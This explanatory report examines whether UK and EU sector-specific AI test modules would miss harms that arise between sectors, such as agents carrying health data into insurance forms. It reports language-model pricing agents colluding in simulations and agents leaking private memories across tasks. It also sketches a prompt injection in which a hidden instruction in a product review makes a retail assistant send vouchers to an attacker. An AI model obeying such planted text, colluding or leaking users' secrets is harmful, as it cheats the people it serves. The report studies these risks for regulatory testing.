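# Whether sector-by-sector AI tests catch the risks that fall between sectors

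## What are sector-specific AI test modules, and who runs them today?

A sector-specific AI test module is a set of tests, with pass criteria, that one regulator or sector body uses to check AI systems for harms in its own field. A financial regulator's module might check whether a chatbot recommends unsuitable loans, while a data protection authority's module might check whether the same chatbot gives away customers' details. When several modules apply to one system, usually on top of a common set of baseline tests, they form a stack. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a financial regulator knows far more about lending than about medical devices. But the stack may still leave gaps, because some harms may belong to no regulator's field and others may appear only when a system works across several fields or interacts with other AI systems.

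No country yet runs a complete stack, but the parts exist in various stages of completion: software that could hold the modules, voluntary test suites for all sectors, and at least one programme in which a regulator works with firms on testing their products. Any estimate of what a full stack would miss must therefore rely on those parts, studies of what existing tests cover, and the experience of other industries.

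### From a single test to a stack

An AI evaluation places a system in a scenario, measures some part of its behaviour and compares the result with a threshold. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the UK public sector, gives the example of an eligibility rule that accepts people with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. The tester enters applicants who meet both conditions, one or neither, plus one with an income of exactly £20,000, and expects the right answer every time. Testers can rarely expect this of a model that has learned from data, so they use a statistical threshold, such as 90% accuracy or a gap of no more than 3% between demographic groups.

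In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, asked for views on a proposed AI testing programme and received 67 responses. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents found it hard to say when a model was ready for use. They asked whether the accuracy threshold should be 90% or 95%, and whether a model should match a human or do significantly better.

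A regulator answers such questions only within its remit, the range of activities and harms that the law assigns to it. The FCA says its objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote effective competition in consumers' interests. Its competition objective overlaps with the work of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law across the UK economy. Both bodies belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where UK regulators coordinate. But the FCA has no authority over a hospital's booking system, even if that system uses the same AI model as a firm the FCA regulates.

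To build a module, a regulator would start from a harm inside its remit, write scenarios in which an AI system could cause that harm, decide what to measure and set the pass mark. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) might shop for health insurance on a customer's behalf. The baseline tests might check whether an instruction hidden on a web page can hijack the agent. A finance module could check whether it chooses suitable cover, and a data protection module whether it sends medical details to insurers that don't need them. An agent that passes all of these tests passes the stack, but the stack covers only the scenarios already in its parts unless someone writes further tests for situations that span more than one module.

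### The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator

The EU's AI Act, which applies to all sectors, requires every member state to open at least one AI regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision before bringing it to market. The FCA introduced the first one, for financial products, in 2016 (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., *The Sandbox Configurator*, 2025). Some of the new AI sandboxes may serve a single sector, such as health care or finance, and sector regulators may take part in them.

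*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026), from a group in Luxembourg, describes an open-source software framework that the parties to a sandbox use to assemble a test environment for a particular AI system. The interface for plugging in tests and the common format for their results stay stable, while developers can replace everything else.

The process starts with a questionnaire about the system's risk category, the people it affects, the sector in which it will operate and the qualities to assess. A language model turns the answers into an "AI System Card", a standard profile that guides the choice of tests. In internal use, the developers saw the model occasionally misclassify the sector and describe affected groups in too little detail. Users can correct the card by hand, but the developers have not yet measured how often these errors occur.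 If tests were divided into sector modules, a misclassified system could be given the wrong ones. A general-purpose agent is not confined to any sector, so it may have no single correct classification.

The next part is the catalogue, a library of automated tests, datasets and checklists for manual review. Third parties can add sector tests without changing the core code, but each plug-in must implement the functions that the interface defines, convert its output into the common format, supply templates for its part of the report, and include documentation in a standard form. Contributors also name the sector their test is for and can declare which legal requirements it addresses.

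A regulator's module would fit that slot well, but no regulator has supplied one yet. The catalogue's ten fully integrated plug-ins are all in the project's own repository and general in scope. They cover topics such as bias, the safety of agents, the accuracy of conventional machine-learning models, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Buscemi and colleagues plan one tier for outside plug-ins that the project has verified and another for unverified ones, but neither operates yet. They also leave open which authority should confirm that a test addresses the legal requirement its author says it does.

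A technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the company, and the supervising authority can require a minimum set. The developers acknowledge a conflict of interest, because a company that influences the selection can get a flattering assessment by leaving tests out. Their partial remedy is to record the selection in the report, so that the authority can see the scope of the assessment along with its results. This should expose skipped tests, but it helps much less with a risk that nobody has written a test for, because the catalogue has no test for that risk that the authority could notice was left out.

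Results from all the tools then go into the shared data model, which extends an existing standard for recording measurements with fields for AI systems, datasets and legal requirements. A fairness score and a completed governance checklist can be stored in the same database and included in the same report. A stack would need a shared format like this so that regulators could use each other's results. But storing two modules' results together doesn't mean that any test has followed a customer's data or money from one sector into the other.

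At the end, the software generates an assessment report with sections for different readers. The authority can attach this report to its exit report, the official document that closes a company's time in the sandbox and can later support an audit.

One pilot has tried part of this. An Italian startup had built a chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, the analyses that EU privacy law requires before risky uses of personal data. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots, played the role of the authority, and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology did the testing. The testers used a public benchmark of attack prompts and a custom test of how well the chatbot completed assessments with different models and languages. Enough of the attacks succeeded that the startup added guardrails. A second run showed improvement, but Buscemi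 and colleagues give no figures for either run. The assessment report became an appendix to the official exit report.

The pilot used the shared data model, the dashboard where the parties discuss results, and the report generator. It did not use the questionnaire, the engine that runs the tests, or the complete tamper-evident log. The testers ran both tests outside the platform and imported the results. The pilot covered a single product, and no sector regulator contributed a module. It is decent evidence that results from different tools can reach an official report in a common form, but it provides almost no evidence about whether several regulators' modules would work together.

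### Other modular designs

Other frameworks mostly divide their tests by quality, such as fairness or security, and leave users to apply them to their own sector. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks under eleven principles, including 17 on safety and six on fairness. Many of the checks concern process. For instance, a company shows that it has a written policy on telling consumers about its AI. The checklist comes with technical testing tools, and developers can write plug-ins for them. Buscemi and colleagues consider AI Verify the closest existing tool to their own in purpose, but they found no documented way to convert results from arbitrary outside tools into a common format.

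Singapore's Starter Kit is narrower. It offers voluntary guidance on testing applications built on large language models, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists its five risks as hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The kit applies to every sector, so it resembles a baseline to which sector modules would be added.

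According to Buscemi and colleagues, COMPL-AI, a research project from 2024, translates the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks for language models. Every user runs the same fixed set, which is convenient for comparing models but less so for examining a particular product in the setting where people will use it.

The UK government's framework does use the word "module", and this can mislead. Boban sets out nine modules:

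- data and input validation
- functionality
- bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- robustness and adversarial testing
- performance and efficiency
- system and integration testing
- user acceptance and ethical review
- continuous monitoring

Departments choose and combine the nine modules according to the type of system and the level of risk (CDDO, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, 2025). None of the modules corresponds to a regulator's remit. The integration module comes closest to addressing harms between sectors, because it follows a whole workflow from the user's input to the final outcome. But it is meant to show that an AI component works properly inside a larger service, and a service can work properly and still cause harm in a field its builders never considered.

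### What the FCA tests

In finance, the FCA runs AI Live Testing, which took in its first firms in October 2025 and helps companies try out AI systems on real customers under controlled conditions. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divide the work into three phases. During discovery, the firm and the regulator discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong, including effects on the wider market where relevant. During framework validation, the firm's plans for testing and monitoring are reviewed, mainly for how well they address the risks already identified. In the third phase, the firm runs the system in the market and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics, and the firm and the regulator evaluate the findings together. Advai, a British AI testing company, provides technical support.

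In AI Live Testing, the firm runs the tests, and the FCA helps shape them and interpret the results. The metrics depend on the product. The FCA calls the programme exploratory and says it does not cover auditing or technical certification. The programme therefore lacks the common pass criteria that would make it a full test module, though a firm that completes it learns a good deal about its system.

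Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA chose to examine the AI system rather than the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a product may rest. The system includes the model, its setting, human oversight, and the controls on inputs and outputs. He argues that the risks of a use can only be understood in context. This seems right for a bank's chatbot. But the same choice ties each engagement to one firm and one use case, and uses outside finance, such as human resources or marketing, may be ineligible. The firm must also discuss any material change in the use case with the FCA. It is hard to see how that condition would work for a general-purpose agent whose use changes with each request.

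The programme is small. The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA reported that many of their applications concerned retail finance. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) named eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects range from credit score insights to anti-money-laundering checks and "agentic payments". Testing runs until the end of 2026, and the FCA expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to judge what the tests caught. A few respondents to the 2025 consultation had already pointed out that firms often evaluate a model in a single setting and then chain it with others, so the interactions also need validating. Payment agents are a concrete example of this difficulty. The FCA recorded this as the respondents' view and did not adopt it as policy.

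The FCA has also issued guidance alongside the programme. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice, some of them from AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the guidance's main subjects as the treatment of consumers (particularly vulnerable customers), governance and operational resilience, and notes the FCA's long-standing position that it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for agentic products in financial services. These are addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, a wider audience than AI Live Testing has had. Such guidance tells companies what the regulator expects of them but does not test any agent in a scenario.

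### Competition authorities and pricing agents

A test module for competition law could check whether AI pricing agents told to maximise profit learn to keep prices high together. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, an academic study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), already tests this by putting pricing agents based on language models into simulated markets with only a few sellers. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level on their own, and innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how far above it they went. A regulator could reuse the scenario and the measurement with little change, but would still need to decide how high a price is too high and which wordings to try.

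The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) cites this work among the studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion, but the authority's own measures are different. Under its guidance, businesses are fully responsible for how their AI agents treat consumers, and Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA also screens for algorithmic collusion, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026). TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* (2026) describes an investigation the CMA opened in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive commercial information through a pricing tool run by CoStar.

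Screening and investigation can deter firms, and they examine real markets, which no simulation fully reproduces. But they begin after the pricing tool is in use, whereas a competition module would run the agent against simulated rivals before its release.

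## Which risks does no module own?

Even a complete stack would leave some risks out. A risk is unowned if no module in the stack tests for it, whether or not some law covers it. This can happen in five main ways:

- The harm lies outside the remit of every regulator that takes part.
- It arises at a hand-off between sectors.
- It appears only in the aggregate, across many transactions or many agents.
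- Several regulators could test for it, so each leaves it to another.
- A law covers it, but no test exercises it.

A single product can involve all five.

### A shopping assistant and four regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has four members: the FCA, the CMA, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). Its foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) describes a hypothetical large UK retailer that uses an AI agent to serve its customers. The agent recommends products, answers complaints, books deliveries, and arranges returns and refunds. It can read customers' profiles and purchase histories. Within set spending limits, it can also place or change orders and issue vouchers. It connects to payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, and to other AI agents that adjust prices and coordinate supplies.

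All four regulators would have reasons to examine it. The middle column below lists the DRCF's concerns. The paper contains no tests, so the questions on the right are only examples of what a module might test.

| Regulator | What could concern it | A question for its module |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | How the assistant uses personal data, how openly the retailer explains this, and whether significant automated decisions, such as offers of credit, have meaningful human involvement | If the assistant refuses someone credit, can a person review the case and change the decision? |
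| FCA | Recommendations of store credit or insurance, which may need authorisation and may fall under the Consumer Duty, the rule that financial firms must deliver good outcomes for consumers | Does the assistant offer more credit to a customer who is already missing repayments? |
| Ofcom | Illegal content and content harmful to children, if the assistant searches several websites or databases and so counts as a search service | Does the assistant show customers fraudulent offers from other sites? |
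| CMA | Refunds, unfair contract terms, poor transparency, steering customers away from rivals, and collusion with competitors | Does the assistant refuse a refund to which the customer is entitled? |

A stack built from these concerns would catch many risks, but which modules apply depends on what the assistant does. As the DRCF first describes it, the assistant serves one retailer and offers no general comparison with other shops. Ofcom's concern arises only if the assistant starts fetching information from elsewhere, for instance to find a substitute for an out-of-stock item.

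The regulators' method also affected what the paper covers. Their experts worked through four possible futures, which differed in how capable agents become and how widely people use them. They looked for overlaps between the regulators' powers that could make cooperation more efficient, and for tensions between their remits. They also discussed new harms, but from each regulator's perspective. This approach is sensible for coordinating four remits but not very good for finding risks outside all of them.

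### Harms outside every participating remit

Some harms fall outside the mandate of every regulator that contributes modules. The DRCF says its paper covers only risks that its members have a mandate to address, and leaves out wider societal and environmental risks.

For example, the retail assistant might make returns so easy that customers order three sizes of each item and send two back. The customers are happy, their data is safe and nobody has received bad financial advice, so the assistant could pass all four modules. But the extra van journeys cause pollution, and tight delivery slots may encourage couriers to drive too fast. Other public bodies deal with pollution and road safety, but they have no module in this stack. Adding more regulators would help, but every product would then need more tests.

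Public services may be a larger omission. In *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, points out that the four regulators concentrate on preventing harm to consumers rather than to citizens using public services. He knew of nobody senior in government who had published a position on how the state will respond to agents that use public services on people's behalf. He worries that the rules for these agents will become an offshoot of the rules for shopping.

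The difference matters because a mistake in a public service can be much harder to put right than a bad purchase. If an agent enters the wrong income on a benefits form, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent, and can't go to another provider. The ICO's remit covers the public sector as well as private companies, so a data protection module could check whether the agent leaks the claimant's details. But none of the four regulators is an obvious choice to write a test of whether the agent fills in the form correctly.

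A product can also cross the boundary of a regulator's remit. Parliament decides which financial activities need authorisation, and the FCA's November guidance on agentic AI deals at length with products near that boundary. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator warned that agents can blur both the line between regulated and unregulated activity and the protections consumers have for their money and data. Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, had said in October that the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

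The FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. A company may need authorisation for this even if it calls itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes how an app that starts by only presenting financial information could later gain functions that bring it under regulation.

An update can add risks that a stack of modules chosen at launch doesn't cover. Suppose the retail assistant only explains store credit at launch, so the retailer reasonably skips the finance module. Six months later, an update lets the assistant apply for credit on a customer's behalf. Unless the update triggers new tests, no module in the stack covers the finance risk from then on. The FCA intends to keep assessing agentic services as they change, which should help if it learns about the change in time.

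### Harms at a hand-off

A hand-off is a point where data, money or authority passes from a step in one sector to a step in another. Harm can arise there even when both steps look fine.

Suppose the retail assistant sees that a customer buys glucose tablets and wrongly guesses that she has diabetes. It then arranges travel insurance for her through one of the retailer's partners and enters the guess on the application as a fact. A data protection module might check that the assistant shares customers' details only with approved partners, and the insurer is one. A finance module might start from a completed application and check that the policy suits the applicant described, which it does. The assistant passes both modules, but the customer pays more for her insurance because of the wrong guess.

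A more ambitious data protection module could catch this, because the ICO's concerns include the accuracy of personal data. But the people writing that module would have to think of insurance, or the people writing the finance module would have to think of shopping baskets.

Agents also remove the pauses between steps. The DRCF calls this "bundling" and gives the example of a shopping or switching agent that, almost at once, collects personal data from various sources, compares products, accepts the terms, starts the payment and passes data to the companies that will fulfil the order. The user may not experience any of these as a separate decision. People who do the same things by hand have a chance at each page to notice a problem, such as a total that looks too high.

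The four regulators could divide this purchase between them, with the ICO examining the privacy notice, the FCA the payment and the CMA the contract terms. Each part might pass even if the customer never had a realistic chance to act on any of it. To find that out, someone would have to run the whole purchase and record where the agent stopped to ask the customer.

The DRCF asks when an agent should consult the user again, and suggests that a request for payment details could be one such point. It also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of requests and start to agree automatically. A test that rewarded every extra request for approval could therefore make consent fatigue worse.

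An agent's authority can also outlast its purpose. In April 2026, after discussions with industry, the DRCF (2026) noted that the user's intent can become unclear as an agent keeps working after the first instruction. One remedy is to let the authority expire, so that an agent looking for a mortgage stops when the customer has one. The companies involved also asked for common standards across the user's whole journey. They have an interest in simpler rules, but such standards would give testers something to measure the hand-offs against.

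A regulator's module normally examines one company's product, but when several companies are involved, it may be unclear which should take the test. In the insurance example, the retailer can say that the insurer should have checked the application, and the insurer can say that it relied on the retailer. When agents exchange and combine data without human oversight, organisations may also struggle to establish which of them is the controller, the party responsible under data protection law for how and why personal data is used, and customers may not know where to complain.

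### Harms that appear only in the aggregate

Some harms become visible only across many transactions. The DRCF discusses one such harm, "choice outsourcing", in which people who let an assistant search, compare and buy for them may stop shopping around. If a platform funds or owns the assistant, the default rankings can steer customers towards a narrow set of products. Sellers then compete for a high place in the rankings instead of offering the best product or price.

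A test of a single purchase would probably miss this. Suppose an assistant recommends a decent kettle from a large brand at a fair price. It could do so a thousand times and pass each time, because no customer got a bad kettle. The harm falls on smaller manufacturers whose kettles the customers never see and, later, on everyone who pays more because there is less competition.

Testers can still check for some aggregate harms. Bias checks already compare groups, since one refused loan proves very little. A tester can submit many simulated loan applications and compare approval rates across groups. A competition module could similarly simulate thousands of purchases and measure how often small sellers appear in the results. But a simulation of one company's assistant leaves out the effects of other companies' assistants.

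Interactions between agents make this harder. The DRCF warns that harm can arise across a network even when each agent in it seems benign. The retail assistant is connected to pricing agents. In Fish and colleagues' simulated markets, such agents reached high prices together without being told to collude. The DRCF rightly treats such results as early evidence, because they come from simulations and controlled experiments rather than real markets.

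The CMA has legal powers that suit aggregate harms. It can study whole markets and impose remedies on large technology firms that it designates as having "strategic market status". Much of this risk therefore has an owner in law, but no module in the stack will cover it unless somebody writes a test with many customers or several sellers' agents in it.

### Harms that each regulator leaves to another

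Some harms fall within several regulators' remits, and each regulator may assume that another is testing for them. Cybersecurity is a likely example, since the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom all have cybersecurity requirements for firms and draw on guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, and the retail assistant reads it and starts sending the attacker vouchers. The ICO might concentrate on leaks of personal data, the FCA on payments and Ofcom on communications networks. These priorities are reasonable, but each regulator might expect one of the others, or the baseline tests, to cover this kind of attack.

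This is a guess about how regulators would behave. Three regulators might instead write nearly identical tests and make the retailer take all of them.

Of the five problems, this is probably the easiest to fix, because the regulators already have the necessary powers and mainly need to agree who will do what. They can do this through the DRCF, although it can't break a deadlock, as Rijo explains in *DRCF* (2026). The regulators also need to be told about the product. In a November letter to ministers, which Loosemore quotes, the four regulators complained that companies had not consistently approached all the relevant regulators early or openly.

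For the vouchers, a baseline test with hidden instructions might be enough. Agreement is harder when regulators want different things from the same behaviour. Data protection law requires an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for a task. The FCA expects firms to detect vulnerable customers and treat them appropriately. An agent may need to look at more data to do that. The FCA and the data protection regulator might both hesitate to test how an agent recognises vulnerable customers, because behaviour that passes one module could look like a failure in the other.

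### Harms that the law covers but no test exercises

The regulators have an answer to much of this. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the joint statement they published on 30 October, sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents. They had already stressed in their March paper that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law. Albu reports that the FCA likewise holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it from a supplier.

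No regulator can write a test for every possible harm, but a general duty to treat customers fairly applies even in situations nobody foresaw. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to run its own tests, including in areas that no regulator's module covers.

But the reply is about legal coverage, not test coverage. A harm has legal coverage if a law forbids it or makes someone answer for it, and some body can enforce that law. A harm has test coverage if at least one test puts the system in a situation where the harm could occur, and would record a failure if it did. The customer whom the assistant wrongly described as diabetic could probably complain under existing law if she ever found out, but that does not mean any test would have caught the mistake. Conversely, Singapore's Starter Kit covers hallucination, though plenty of hallucinations break no law.

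In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that respondents raised in the DRCF's consultation, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for bad advice that its chatbot had given a passenger. Legal coverage got the passenger compensation and gave other companies a reason to check their chatbots, but only after the passenger had relied on the advice.

A more recent example is Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which became subject to the same legal duties when it launched in the UK on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that it had spent several weeks discussing consumer law with Meta, and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. Discussions are continuing, and the CMA will review how Muse works in practice as more people use it. The statement covers only consumer protection. The other DRCF members are talking to Meta about similar issues in their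 own fields.

Some of this work doesn't require testing the agent, since a lawyer can find an unfair contract term by reading the contract. But the CMA also expects suppliers to present an agent in a way that matches how it actually operates, and to give customers easy control over what it can access and do. Checking this requires using the agent and watching what happens. Meta may have run such tests before the launch, but the CMA doesn't mention any. On the CMA's account, the law covered Muse from its first day in the UK, but the regulator had yet to review its behaviour.

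The FCA's approach leaves a similar gap between duties and tests. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The November guidance also asks financial firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments an agent instructs.

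Some of this would not be hard to test. A tester could have an agent whose authority expired yesterday ask a bank to make a payment, and see whether the bank makes it.

The regulators can rely less on companies to fill such gaps when a harm is hard to trace to its source, because legal responsibility is then a weaker incentive. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split between the company that makes the model, the one that builds a system on it and the one that deploys that system. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in legal liability remain, above all for model developers. If she is right, even the legal coverage is less complete than the regulators' reply suggests. The FCA itself called for tougher AI rules in July, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

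Even a conscientious retailer that tests its own assistant thoroughly may have no access to the insurer's systems and no way to see how rival shops' pricing agents will respond. Companies told the DRCF that agents act and change much faster than current governance processes can review them.

The DRCF regulators have also set up an online form where people can describe their experiences with Muse and other agents. It should uncover problems that no test anticipated, such as a payment the user never meant to approve. It will be less useful for harms that people can't see, such as an insurance price based on a wrong guess about their health.

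## Why can a system pass every module and still cause harm?

An insurance price can also go wrong when an agent makes no guesses and uses only true facts. Suppose a woman asks her personal agent to book a hospital appointment and lets it read her health record to find the referral. The record shows that she is waiting for a heart scan. A month later, she asks the same agent to renew her private health insurance. The form doesn't ask about future tests, but the agent mentions the scan in an optional box for other information. The insurer raises her premium. She had no duty to disclose the scan and would have left the box empty.

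Each task could pass its own module. The harm comes from what the agent carried from one task to the other.

### What passing the stack establishes

A module consists of a set of scenarios S, a property P that the agent must satisfy in them, and a tolerated failure rate. The agent passes if it breaches P in no more than the tolerated share of runs. Three invented modules might examine the woman's agent:

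| Module | Scenarios (S) | Required property (P) | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | The agent books appointments using a patient's record | It opens the record only with consent and books the right appointment | 1% |
| Finance | The agent renews insurance policies | Everything it writes on the form is true, and the cover suits the customer | 1% |
| Data protection | The agent fills in forms from a profile that the tester supplies | It sends only the details that the recipient needs | 1% |

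The agent passes all three modules. It had consent to open the record, and what it wrote on the insurance form was true. The data protection module tests for the right property, but none of its test profiles contains a health record.

Each module's results support the claim that the agent rarely breaches P in situations like those in S. Together, the results establish safety in real use only if the scenarios cover the situations that people put the agent in, every harm breaches at least one P, and the agent behaves the same way after other tasks as it does at the start of a fresh test.

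Coverage is hard to achieve because each regulator writes scenarios for its own sector. An agent that can do ten kinds of task can do two different ones in a row in 90 ways, and ten single-task modules test none of these sequences. Most are harmless, such as booking a restaurant and then ordering groceries. But a hospital booking followed by an insurance renewal can be harmful, and someone has to test that sequence to find out.

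Extra scenarios alone wouldn't fix the finance module. If its testers had run the renewal straight after the booking, they would still have recorded a pass, because they were checking whether statements were true, and the statement about the heart scan was true.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call this kind of harm "compositional". By their definition, each step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened if any step were missing, and the chain as a whole moves information out of the setting in which the person shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person. In their example, a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers tells a chatbot about a fear of relapse. The chatbot later helps with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft doesn't mention cancer, but it includes regular hospital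 follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

An unlawful step can still pass a module that doesn't check for the breach, so the argument about tests doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's step was lawful. A privacy lawyer might object that it was unlawful, since EU law restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. KC and colleagues reply that the chatbot's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers both conversations, though a court might well read that purpose more narrowly.

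### What agents carry over

The tests in the table start with a fresh agent, but the woman's agent had a month of memories. Her permission to read the health record may also never have expired, in which case the agent could open the record again while filling in the insurance form.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory. They wrote 288 cases in which a user's past sessions together reveal a secret that no single session contains. For example, one session might give the date of an appointment, another its booking code, and a third show that the code stands for a counselling programme. The agent then got an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and was told not to volunteer private facts unnecessarily. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the agent stated the complete secret in at least two of three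 attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The figure was 22.9% when the agent was given the full history and zero when it was given none.

These results come from a small model, so the rates may not hold for the best current agents. But testing each session separately would have revealed no secret to protect.

Larger models have a related problem. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user and then asked questions about an unrelated part of the user's life. The median model let irrelevant memories affect its answers inappropriately in 53% of cases. This figure is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers had searched for difficult cases and the models only held conversations, without tools.

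Leaks can also accumulate across tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), after 48 tasks, a small model had leaked at least once about 26% of the details it should have withheld. A version with special training stayed below 5%, so developers can reduce the problem. Both the problem and the improvement would be hard to detect with a module that tests one task at a time.

### A proof with three capabilities

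*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe and become unsafe in combination. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule that lets a system with both u₁ and u₂ reach f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but a system that combines the two can.

In the insurance example, u₁ is reading the health record, u₂ is writing to the insurer, and f is using the record to set a premium without the woman's agreement. The health module tests u₁ and the finance module tests u₂.

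Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. Security researchers have known for decades that harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. The proof is still useful because it shows that the problem can arise only when some capability requires two or more others together. If each capability depends on only one other, combining safe sets of capabilities always gives a safe set.

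Such rules are common. Spera analysed 900 task records from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. This suggests that many agents fall outside the safe special case. The figure doesn't measure danger, because most of these steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules.

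The theorem shows that checking two abilities separately can't rule out harm from combining them. It doesn't show that such harm is likely, since an agent may be able to read health records and write to insurers without ever mixing the two. If someone had a list of all the smallest dangerous combinations, a computer could quickly check an agent against it. But compiling that list is computationally hard in general and requires people who know which combinations are dangerous.

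### Ten hand-offs and 300 clean runs

Small failure rates can add up even when every module tests for the right thing. Suppose a task has ten hand-offs and an agent just meets a 1% error threshold at each, with errors independent of one another. The chance of no error is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the agent would make at least one error in 9.6% of tasks.

Real errors are probably not independent, because the same model usually takes every step and may repeat a mistake. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error ranges from 1%, if all ten errors always occur together, to 10%, if no two ever do.

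Testers also have to establish the 1%. If they see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure.

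If ten hand-offs each have 300 clean runs and the runs are independent, the 95% limit on the whole chain's failure rate is about 1%, the same as for each hand-off. Adding the ten limits would give 10%, but it compounds their pessimism, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* discusses. An agent with a 1% failure rate at every hand-off would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing all 3,000 clean runs.

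So separate tests give more assurance than the simple sum implies, but only about the situations tested. If the woman's agent renews 300 policies perfectly with an empty memory, testers learn nothing about a renewal that follows a hospital booking, and another 30,000 such runs wouldn't help.

### When passing every module is enough

Engineers who verify software have long had to reason about a whole system from checks on its parts. One method, assume-guarantee reasoning, gives each component a contract, which states an assumption about what the component's surroundings supply and a guarantee about what the component does in return. A component satisfies its contract if it meets the guarantee whenever the assumption is true, even if it breaks the guarantee when the assumption is false. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a customer service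 agent that assumes another service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

Two contracts fit together if the first guarantees what the second assumes. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this idea to a care robot that visits residents in their rooms. The first check guarantees that the robot's plan targets only authorised rooms. The second assumes such a plan and guarantees that the robot acts only in conditions its certificate covers. The third assumes those conditions and guarantees that the robot doesn't hit anyone. The chance that at least one check fails is at most the sum of their failure rates, whether or not the failures are independent.

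In the insurance example, the method exposes the finance module's unwritten assumption that everything the agent remembers is suitable for an insurance form. The health module doesn't guarantee this, but it could add a guarantee that the agent deletes the record after the booking or labels it "for booking only". With a label, the finance module would also have to check that the agent obeys it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists similar conditions for a chain of security checks. For instance, an agent's authority may grow only through a separate, authenticated grant, and warning labels on data must survive ordinary hand-offs.

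A stack of separate modules is therefore enough under four conditions:

1. Every step in real use satisfies the assumptions of a module that tests it.
2. Earlier steps guarantee what later steps assume, including what the agent remembers and what it still has permission to do.
3. The guarantees together exclude the harms that matter.
4. The failure rates add up to a total that the regulators can accept.

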